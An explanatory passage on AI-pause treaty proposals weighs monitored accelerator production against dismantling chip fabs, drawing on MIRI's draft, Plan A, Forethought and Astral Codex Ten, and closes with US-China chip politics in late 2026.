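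Ten years is a reasonable estimate for rebuilding the EUV industry, given how long ASML and its suppliers took to build it. But destroying that industry alone would not delay a race by ten years, because fabs could still make accelerators with immersion scanners. A ten-year delay would also require dismantling those scanners, and most 28 nm production with them, so phones and computers would fall back to the technology of the 2000s.

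Plan A's defenders reply that dismantling makes secret projects more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 accelerators would matter little in a world with billions of them, but it could be decisive if almost none were left. Supporters of dismantling answer that accelerators wear out in about five years and that a secret project could not replace them.

Declared accelerators also wear out, so the value of dismantling the fabs depends on how long the treaty lasts. On the first day, dismantling them would add no delay, because each state could still seize the accelerators on its territory. After about five years, most of those accelerators would be worn out, and a state would have to rebuild the industry before it could train anything dangerous. Under monitored production, fabs would keep replacing old accelerators, so a state would always have a stock to seize.

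Scher and colleagues doubt that a longer breakout time is worth losing AI chips that inspectors can monitor. They would ban production only if monitoring it or preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

Their position is strongest if governments can disable accelerators after a state withdraws. The draft provides for remote deactivation, but Scher and colleagues estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state will take two to five years to develop. Until then, the main safeguard would be to keep accelerators at a few known sites that other states could attack. The MIRI draft would therefore depend at first on much the same threat as Plan A, though with far fewer accelerators at stake.

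Forethought suggests a middle course: ban the construction of new fabs and data centers, and let AI improve slowly through software. Governments could build more later if that turned out to be safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing fabs. Forethought leans toward this option but is unsure, because more computing power would let developers use large models that reason in readable text, which may be easier to keep safe, and because software advances are more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

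The two sides also disagree about what to do during a long pause. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments should use the time quickly, while an agreement holds, citing the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the short life of the Iran deal. Supporters of dismantling also fear a collapse, but they want to ensure that countries would lack the means to race if one happened.

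According to thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the planners are sympathetic to their own "Plan S", which would halt AI development, but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees in the same article. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

### The United States and China in late 2026

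Neither monitored production nor dismantling is close to becoming policy. GZERO Media (2026) reported that by August 2026 the American and Chinese governments were trying to limit confrontation, after American economic pressure had failed to make China give way. Its founder, Ian Bremmer, warned that competition over AI and semiconductors could end the truce. That truce covers trade, and letting the other side's inspectors into a fab would be a much larger step. The main chip measure before Congress in early December, the MATCH Act, would restrict Chinese fabs and impose no obligations on American ones. The Netherlands, whose cooperation any of these packages would need, was lobbying against the Act. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.
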